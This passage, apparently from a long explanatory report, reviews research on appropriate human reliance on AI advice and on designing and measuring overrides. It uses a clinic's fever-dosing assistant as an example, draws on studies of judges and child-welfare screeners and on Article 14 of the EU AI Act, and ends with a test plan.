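Only this demonstration affected how well people's trust in individual predictions fitted the AI's performance, and it did so inconsistently. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the effect was significant for three of six measures of the AI's performance, and for people's estimates of its accuracy it was significant for four of six. People's general trust in the system did not differ after the researchers accounted for how trusting they were to begin with. The paper's abstract calls the effect on individual predictions reliable, but its discussion calls it inconsistent,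 which fits these counts better.

People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, perhaps because the researchers didn't tell them which predictions were correct. In the game Bansal and colleagues used, by contrast, players learned the AI's weak spots from immediate feedback.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions was calibrated, and the introduction about 3 per cent. But the AI was more accurate on some sets than others, so calibration would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction the same. In the raw trust ratings, the sets explained 6 per cent of the variation and the introductions 5 per cent.

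The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the demonstration would stop anyone from following a wrong prediction. If the clinic tries a demonstration, it should choose a failure that users can prevent. The demonstration could show the same fever question with and without "for a six-year-old", and the different doses that result. This would show people what to type as well as give them a reason to worry, whereas a warning about blurred images does only the latter.

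### Explanations and evidence that people can check

Explanations of an AI's answers often made people more likely to accept wrong ones, although designers had hoped for years that explanations would help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason in 2023. In their five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026).

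Microsoft's *appropriate reliance* guidance gives an example of an explanation that is easy to check. An AI that has solved a maze draws its path from the start to the exit, and the user can see at a glance whether the path crosses a wall.

The invented scale shows why the effort of checking matters. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the dose is wrong, and a wrong dose would be a loss of 100. Checking is then worth up to 5. If the effort of finding and reading the medicine's leaflet is 8, a sensible parent will skip it. If the assistant shows the line of the dosing table it used, which begins with the word "Adults", the effort might be only 0.5, and the parent should check.

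But suppose the parent thinks the assistant has the child's record, and so puts the chance of a mistake at 0.1 per cent. Checking is then worth only 0.1, which is less than the effort of even a glance. That belief still needs correcting, even when the evidence is easy to check.

#### The fact-checking experiment

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty, and it was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

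| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, but people who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people better or worse at spotting wrong verdicts.

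Still, people in this experiment read far more than in earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites. In one of those studies, participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Here, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. The clinic should therefore include the relevant line of the dosing table in the answer instead of linking to a leaflet.

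Warren and colleagues think people judged the AI well mainly because they had access to evidence. That is plausible, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a parent who rejects a dose at three in the morning has to find another one.

Two other results suggest limits to how much evidence helps. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less, so those most at risk of over-reliance may be the least likely to check. Because the researchers had removed the sources' names, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

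#### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, which gives people unjustified confidence. Sun (2026) warns of this in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment. For example, the assistant might describe a dose as "based on the patient's age" when it had simply used the adult dose.

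People may learn little about a model from studying its explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 per cent.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Some people have the information they need but don't use it. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making people commit to their own answer first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make people reconsider.

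Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions with AI advice in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing people to think reduced over-reliance significantly more than standard explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such people are also more likely to over-rely on AI, so forcing functions may be least effective for the people who most need them. Most of the favourable evidence comes from single decisions, not conversations.

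Forcing also depends on the user having something to contribute. Asking a parent to guess the dose before seeing it would waste their time, and the guess might stick in their mind. Asking them to enter the patient's age first makes better use of what they know. They may still relax after answering, as people did after clarifying questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

The burden on users is a reason not to force everyone to stop and think. As an invented example, suppose a step that makes users stop and think imposes a burden equal to 3 units of harm and prevents half of the harm from wrong answers, each of which does 100 units. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong, the step prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm per question, less than the burden. If 20 per cent are wrong, it prevents 10 units. A designer therefore needs a way to pick out the risky cases.

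### Interrupting when beliefs diverge

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, August 2026) uses estimates of both sides' beliefs to decide when a system should interrupt. The paper calls this "friction", but the system does the extra work by clarifying, verifying, redirecting or refusing, and the user doesn't have to complete a thinking exercise.

Their method compares four beliefs about what a phrase refers to. In the fever case, they would be:

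| Belief | Patient |
|---|---|
| Whom the parent means | The six-year-old |
| Whom the assistant takes the parent to mean | An adult |
| Whom the parent thinks the assistant has in mind | The six-year-old |
| Whom the assistant thinks the parent has in mind | An adult |

The two sides mean different patients, but each thinks they mean the same one, so neither has a reason to bring it up. A system that checked the conversation only for signs of confusion would find none.

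The researchers studied recorded conversations in which one person guided another along a route and their maps differed slightly. For example, the guide's map might show two copies of a landmark and the follower's only one, so the guide could mean the copy missing from the follower's map. GPT-5 estimated what each person thought the other had in mind. A formula combined these estimates with what each person had in mind and signs such as hesitation to score how much an interruption was needed. The method found 65 per cent of the misunderstandings in the test conversations, but only 26 per cent without the estimates of what each person thought the other had in mind.

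Training a model to act on the score was less clearly worthwhile. The researchers scored each model with F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary interruptions:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard preference training | 0.34 |
| Two kinds of training that used the score directly | 0.42 |
| No extra training, but a summary of the beliefs in the prompt | 0.41 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 0.49–0.51 |
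| A trained version that interrupted every time | 0.60 |

Giving an ordinary model a summary of the beliefs worked about as well as the special training, and adding examples worked better. The clinic could try this with a prompt alone. F1 is a poor guide here because a model that always interrupted scored highest, as the last row shows. Interruptions were necessary in 120 of the 278 test cases, but in the full set of test conversations only 9 per cent of the references had led to a misunderstanding, so constant interruption would usually have been pointless.

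All of this work used recordings, so when GPT-5 reconstructed what people had believed, it could use later remarks in which they discovered the mistake. A live assistant has to decide before the parent acts, and the parent may discover the mistake only after giving the dose.

### Adapting advice to who is more likely to be right

Most methods for calibrating trust encourage people to doubt the AI when its confidence is low. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Who Should I Trust* that this can be bad advice, because the user may be even less likely to be right. A user with a 45 per cent chance of being right should follow an AI with a 60 per cent chance, but a user with a 95 per cent chance should not follow an AI with an 85 per cent chance.

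A system therefore needs an estimate of how likely the user is to be right about each case. The researchers' task was to predict from facts such as a person's job whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They built the estimate in four steps:

1. The user makes predictions for a small number of cases.
2. A program works out simple rules that would produce those predictions.
3. The user corrects any rules that don't match how they think.
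4. For each new case, the program applies the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculates how often the user would be right, giving more weight to the closest matches.

Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using this estimate with 293 people. The system could display the user's and the AI's chances of being right. It could show its recommendation first when the AI was more likely to be right, and have the user decide first when the user was. Or it could adapt the recommendation itself. All three led to more appropriate trust than showing only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, and team performance improved. Most measures of people's experience of the process did not differ significantly, so these methods didn't seem to cause the frustration that forcing often does.

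Showing the recommendation first works because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. A designer who does this exploits a bias instead of informing the user. If the system misjudges the user's ability, it will steer a competent person towards a worse answer. Displaying both the user's and the system's chances of being right at least lets the user disagree with the estimate.

A clinic can assign each part of the decision to whoever knows more about it, even though it can't collect practice predictions from worried parents. The parent should settle the facts about the patient before the assistant recommends a dose.

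### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the user would accept a wrong answer:

| Cause | Example | What to try first | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The parent thinks the assistant has the child's record | One sentence that corrects the belief, just before the decision it affects | A lesson on how language models work |
| Wrong generalisation | The assistant was right about an adult's headache, so the parent trusts it to notice that a cold remedy also contains paracetamol | Guidance on what each side knows, with an example of a failure the user can prevent | A general confidence score |
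| Inattention | The parent knows the assistant can't see the record but doesn't notice that the dose is for an adult | The age and the relevant line of the dosing table beside the dose, with a forced pause only when the risk is high | A long explanation, or the same warning on every answer |

The clinic can find out which cause is most common before it builds anything. In a hypothetical trial, 100 parents accept an adult dose for a fictional six-year-old, and researchers ask each of them why. Sixty thought the assistant had the record, 25 assumed it would have asked if the age mattered, and 15 had not noticed that the dose was for adults. The sentence about the record should come first, but it can prevent at most 60 of the 100 mistakes. The clinic should then repeat the trial with new parents, because some who no longer think the assistant has the record may still miss the word "adult".

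## Designing override and measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Some parents will get an adult dose for a child even after the clinic has told them that the assistant can't see medical records. Their last protection is to override the advice by rejecting the dose or correcting the assumption behind it. A button marked "This is wrong" is easy to add, but it is harder to make sure that people can use it when it matters and to find out whether the answers they reject are wrong.

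### What a usable override needs

People need the authority to override an AI system's recommendation without asking permission or expecting blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that judges risked less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a mathematical model of similar pressure, in which a recommendation becomes a default and rejecting it has a downside for the decision-maker.

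Suppose a nurse at the clinic reviews the assistant's answers to difficult questions. If the nurse has to justify every change but never an approval, approving is safer for the nurse, even when a change would be better for the patient. The nurse also needs enough time. Reviewing 40 answers in an hour leaves 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to read the dose but not to open the patient's record.

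An override is most useful when the person knows something the system doesn't. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for letting a judge overrule an algorithm: errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. A parent may similarly know that the patient is six when the assistant doesn't. Someone who knows only what the assistant knows may still spot a mistake, but has less reason to expect their judgment to be better than the assistant's.

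The action should also be reversible. A parent can't take back a dose that the child has swallowed, so the app must offer the override before it shows the final dose, while a wrong entry can still be changed. It should let the parent undo the override too, in case they typed 16 instead of 6.

Finally, the app should record the reason for an override, but only after the override has taken effect, so that the form doesn't delay the right dose. Four choices would be enough: "The patient is a child", "The weight is wrong", "The dose looks wrong" and "Something else". If overriding is too much trouble, people will do it where the clinic has no record of it, for example by closing the app and guessing the dose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithms tended to move discretion into less visible areas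 of work instead of removing it.

### What an override log can show

For each override, the log should contain the assistant's estimate of the situation, its advice, what the user changed and why. The clinic can then check a sample of overrides against its patient records and dosing table to see whether the assistant or the user was right.

Suppose that 60 parents in one month choose "The patient is a child", and 45 of them used the clinic's app instead of its website. If the records confirm the children's ages and the two channels get similar numbers of questions, the assistant is probably overestimating the chance of an adult among app users. Another 25 parents choose "The dose looks wrong", but the dose was correct in 22 of these cases. Those parents were mistaken, and the developers could help by showing the line of the dosing table that the assistant used. (These figures are invented.)

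The log contains no trace of wrong answers that people accepted, so the clinic must also check a random sample of answers that nobody overrode. Without it, a low override rate is impossible to interpret. In each of these invented cases, users override 20 of 1,000 answers, or 2 per cent:

| Wrong answers | Wrong answers overridden | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
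| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, the assistant is usually right and users catch every mistake. In the second, they miss four mistakes in five. In the third, the assistant is just as accurate as in the first, but users reject only good advice. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that a system is trustworthy or that its users rely on it too much. Users may also have wanted to override more often but lacked the authority or the time.

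### Measuring switching and self-reliance

A better measure compares the user's first answer, the system's advice and the user's final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, people gave a first answer before seeing the advice at least some of the time.

The review rejects several popular measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which people changed to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right, and nor do ratings of trust and confidence. Accuracy does, but it can't show whether people distinguished good advice from bad or just happened to agree with good advice.

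Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 address this problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the user held firm.

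Suppose the clinic tests the assistant on 200 invented cases. In 30 cases, the user's first answer was wrong and the assistant's was right, and users switched in 24 of them. In another 20, the user's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, and users kept their answer in 8 of them.

Relative AI reliance = 24 / 30 = 0.80

Relative self-reliance = 8 / 20 = 0.40

Users took good advice most of the time, but they also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 12 of 20 cases. In the other 150 cases, the users and the assistant agreed from the start, and both were right in 140 of them. If nobody changed those answers, the overall results hide the problem. The table compares these users with a second invented group that started with the same answers:

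| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 24 of 30 (0.80) | 30 of 30 (1.00) |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 14 of 20 (0.70) |
| Final answers that matched the assistant's | 93% | 93% |
| Final answers that were right | 86% | 92% |

Both groups agreed with the assistant equally often. Even the first group's accuracy looks good compared with that of the assistant alone, which was right in 85 per cent of cases, and the users alone, who were right in 80 per cent. Only the self-reliance figure shows how often users in that group abandoned their own correct judgements.

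#### Reading the two figures together

The first group switched in 80 per cent of disagreements when the assistant was right and 60 per cent when it was wrong, so they could only slightly tell the two cases apart. People who couldn't tell them apart at all would switch equally often in both, and their two scores would add up to 1. The first group's scores add up to 1.20 and the second group's to 1.70.

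A low self-reliance score doesn't necessarily mean that users were careless. The assistant was right in 30 of the 50 disagreements, so users who couldn't tell good advice from bad would get the most answers right by always switching to its answer. They would score 1.00 for reliance on the assistant and 0 for self-reliance. The clinic should check whether users had the information they needed to reject the wrong advice, as a parent who accepts an adult dose for a six-year-old does.

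The clinic needs both scores because it can improve either one by making the other worse. A frightening warning might lead users to reject all advice, which would raise self-reliance to 1.00 and cut switching to zero. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that lowering trust reduces reliance on right and wrong advice alike, so people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on advice.

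#### Which constructs are sound

Raees and Papangelis find three approaches across 22 studies. Ten studies measure only whether people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten use the two relative measures, which give better evidence of judgement because they count only cases in which the person had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. The remaining two use a "dominance" approach, which covers every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

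The wider approach includes cases that the relative measures leave out. For example, a parent and the assistant may both miss that a cold remedy contains paracetamol. They agree from the start, so neither score changes, but the child could still get too much of the drug. The clinic should count these shared mistakes separately.

It should also publish the counts behind its percentages. The formula for over-reliance in the review's appendix divides harmful switches by all disagreements, which gives 12 / 50, or 24 per cent, for the first group. Dividing by only the cases in which the assistant was wrong gives 12 / 20, or 60 per cent. Twenty cases are also too few for a precise result, because a score of 0.40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.22 to 0.61.

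The measures work best when a question has a definite right answer, such as a dose. Raees and Papangelis warn that the measures may not suit generative AI, whose answers can be partly right. Nearly all the studies recruited lay people, usually crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Most measured separate decisions rather than how reliance changes over time. Field studies fill some of these gaps, though they usually can't record what people would have decided before seeing the advice.

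### When judges override risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode the recommendations that came with such scores. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people but ranks them as the algorithm does will match the algorithm's results.

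Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overriding raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a log of only how often each judge disagreed would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little weight to aggravating factors, which predicted more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious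 violent offence while on release.

These results depend on an estimate, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues made that estimate using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges with different release rates. The sample was also small, at 62 judges.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence on AI and judges, including less discouraging results from a randomised trial with 1,891 cases in which only some judges saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Those judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. According to a 2025 analysis described in the review, the tool alone misclassified more defendants than judges alone did and was unnecessarily harsh. Automating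 decisions with that tool would probably have made them worse, whereas the algorithm that Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better than most judges.

Virginia judges who saw risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes relied on the scores less over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes that they were lenient towards young defendants despite high scores. This may not have been a mistake, because sentences also reflect ideas about punishment and responsibility. A judge can accept that a young person is likely to reoffend and still consider a long sentence unjust. Departures from the tool's advice were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests bias. If judges recorded their reasons for departing from the advice, this could help a court investigate, although a biased judge might not give the real reason.

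Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in this research that judges rely on algorithms too much. Albright's results suggest that algorithms influence judges more than that, at least in borderline cases. The two findings are compatible because a judge can reject many recommendations and still follow some for fear of blame.

### When child-welfare screeners saw the wrong score

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

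A software fault made some scores wrong, often because the system recorded a zero instead of a real value from a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have produced.

| Calls | Result |
|---|---|
| Score shown was 11 to 15, but should have been higher | Staff investigated almost 60% |
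| Score shown was 11 to 15, and was correct or too high | Staff investigated about 30% |
| Tool called for an investigation | Staff investigated 66% |
| Tool called for an investigation, but should not have | Staff investigated 57% |

The staff were particularly good at catching scores that were too low. Of the calls in the first row that they investigated, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent for other calls in the same range. They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to whether they investigated.

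De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The staff had heard the call, could look up the correct history and had time to do so. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and had the authority to disagree with it. The tool also gave no explanation. Seeing the faulty inputs might have helped staff notice the error, or might have persuaded them not to check the original records.

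Staff may not have noticed the fault. They would have produced the same pattern if they had formed an opinion from the call and the records, then given the score only moderate weight. That is still encouraging for designers, because it means people can protect a decision from a faulty system without diagnosing the fault. In the fever case, a parent who chooses the child's dose from the leaflet doesn't need to know why the assistant recommended the adult one.

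### Whether override still helps as systems improve

A better system makes fewer mistakes for people to catch, but gives them more right answers to reject by mistake. Suppose that users override 40 per cent of wrong answers, always replacing them with right ones, and 2 per cent of right answers, always replacing them with wrong ones. If *e* is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, the change in accuracy is:

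Change = 0.40e − 0.02(1 − e)

Override raises accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when 10 per cent of the system's answers are wrong, but lowers it by about 1.2 points when 2 per cent are wrong. It has no net effect when 4.8 per cent are wrong. Improving the system can therefore make a useful override harmful, even if the users and the button stay the same.

The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. The invented scale used earlier rates the harm of an overdose at 100 and of a dose that is too weak at 5. If the override prevents an overdose each time it corrects a wrong answer, and leads to a weak dose each time it rejects a right one, it is worthwhile as long as more than 0.25 per cent of answers are wrong.

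The experimental evidence fits the first calculation. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed more benefit.

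This average is weak evidence about what happens when people have information that the AI lacks. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions made professional radiologists more likely to be right, on average, only when the radiologists also had contextual information. The bail judges also had extra information, but most used it badly. Extra information helps only if it is relevant and people know how much weight to give it.

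People may also stop paying attention as a system gets better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, with the more experienced recruiters driving most of the improvement. The paper suggests that the best joint results may sometimes require a worse AI. This is a good reason to test a health assistant together with its users after every upgrade, though not to give patients a worse one.

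Long use of an AI system could also weaken the skills people need to override it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that health professionals who depend on AI may lose diagnostic ability. The Allegheny staff had experience working without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Recent work on judges hasn't settled whether people have less reason to override a more capable system, because most of the tools judges use are simple formulas based on a few facts about a defendant. For a health assistant, the answer likely differs between parts of the decision. A more capable model will have better pharmacology knowledge, so parents will have less reason to override its dosing table, but it still won't have a patient's age unless someone supplies it. The clinic should make it very easy to override facts about the patient, and send disagreements about the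 dose itself to a nurse or pharmacist.

### How often people question chatbots in real conversations

Chatbot users rarely have an override button, so they have to object in words. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often users do this. The researchers used a language model to label 489,283 user messages, each paired with the chatbot answer before it, from two public collections of conversations.

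In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7 per cent of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user continued without visible objection.

People did not necessarily rely too much on the other 71.3 per cent of answers. Nobody checked whether the answers were right, and users may have looked things up elsewhere. The figure has the same weakness as an override rate. Both collections contain conversations that people chose to share or agreed to provide, which may not be typical. One person reviewed a sample of the messages labelled as checks or challenges and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but the study didn't measure how many checks or challenges the model had missed.

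Users also vary widely around the average. In conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. A clinic that looked only at the average could miss a large group who never question anything.

The wording of an answer made little difference to the kind of response people gave. They were slightly more likely to ask for support for an answer, and to dispute it, when it expressed uncertainty. 31.9 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a written web address. Some of these appeals were detected in error, and the collections may not have preserved every source, but users often had little to inspect.

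The clinic can apply the same distinction between checking and disputing to its own logs. A parent who writes "Is that right for a child?" is checking, and needs to see the relevant line of the dosing table. A parent who writes "No, she's six" has overridden the assumption that the patient is an adult, so the assistant should first withdraw the adult dose.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

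The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
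- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Those products include medical devices, so the later date could apply to a health assistant if the law treats it as part of a medical device.

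The article calls for awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum for self-reliance or require anyone to measure it. A provider might try to comply by displaying a warning that people tend to trust AI too much, but the standard warning in the CRiDiT chatbot had little visible effect on its users. The right to override is more concrete, but it would be little help to a nurse whose clinic allowed no time to use it.

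The article also concerns people whose assigned job is oversight. That would include the nurse, but probably not a parent asking about a fever. A clinic could give its nurse every power on the list and still leave the parent with no way to correct the patient's age.

### A test plan for the clinic

The clinic can test override before launch by giving parents invented cases and adding mistakes to some of the advice. It should never add mistakes to advice about a real patient. The numbers in this plan are also invented. The clinic's doctors should set the pass criteria before the test begins.

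#### Conditions and duration

The clinic recruits 400 parents and assigns them at random to four groups of 100:

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| A | Choose a dose from a leaflet, then see advice from the current assistant |
| B | The same, but the assistant says that it can't see records, asks for the patient's age and shows the line of the dosing table it used |
| C | The same as B, with an override button and a list of reasons |
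| D | The same as C, but without choosing a dose first |

Group D is needed because choosing a dose first may make people think harder than they would at home. If group D accepts many more wrong answers than group C, then group C's scores overstate how well people would do at home.

Each participant works through five cases a week for eight weeks, because a single session could miss a decline in attention or a gradual change like the one among judges in Virginia. After each session, the researchers explain every mistake so that nobody comes away with a dangerous belief about medicines. These explanations will make participants more careful than ordinary users, but leaving them misinformed would be worse.

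#### Seeded errors

Eight of the 40 answers contain a mistake, two in each fortnight and in random positions. There are two examples of each kind:

- an adult dose for a child
- a dose based on an old weight after the parent has corrected it
- a dose that ignores the paracetamol in a cold remedy
- a dose from the wrong line of the table.

The leaflet and the case description contain enough information to catch every mistake. A real assistant should be wrong much less often than one time in five, and people may be less alert when mistakes are rare. But with one mistake in 100 answers, most participants would see none.

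#### Measures and pass criteria

The researchers calculate switching and self-reliance for groups A, B and C. They also count shared mistakes, time each override and ask participants at the end whether the assistant can see medical records. If participants first choose the right dose in half of the seeded cases, each of these groups will provide about 400 chances to keep a correct answer. That is enough to measure a self-reliance score near 0.80 to within about 5 percentage points, allowing for some similarity between each person's answers.

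| Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Held firm against wrong advice | At least 0.80 in group C |
| Switched to right advice | No more than 10 points lower in group C than in group A |
| Accepted an adult dose for a child | No more than 10 of 200 cases in group C, and the same in group D |
| Change over time | Self-reliance in the last two weeks no more than 10 points below the first two |
| Working override | The assistant withdraws the rejected dose every time |

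The assistant has to meet all five. A high self-reliance score wouldn't make up for users rejecting good advice, and good results on both wouldn't make up for a button that leaves the wrong dose on the screen. If group B does as well as group C, the message about records accounts for most of the benefit, but the clinic should keep the button for mistakes the message can't prevent.

After launch, the clinic should check 200 overridden answers and 200 accepted ones against its records each month. Even if all 200 accepted answers were right, up to about 1.5 per cent of all accepted answers could still be wrong, so several months of good results are better evidence than one. The developers should repeat the full test whenever they change the model or the information available to it. For example, if the assistant gains access to medical records, a parent who corrects the age may be fixing an error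 in the record or may have opened the wrong child's file.
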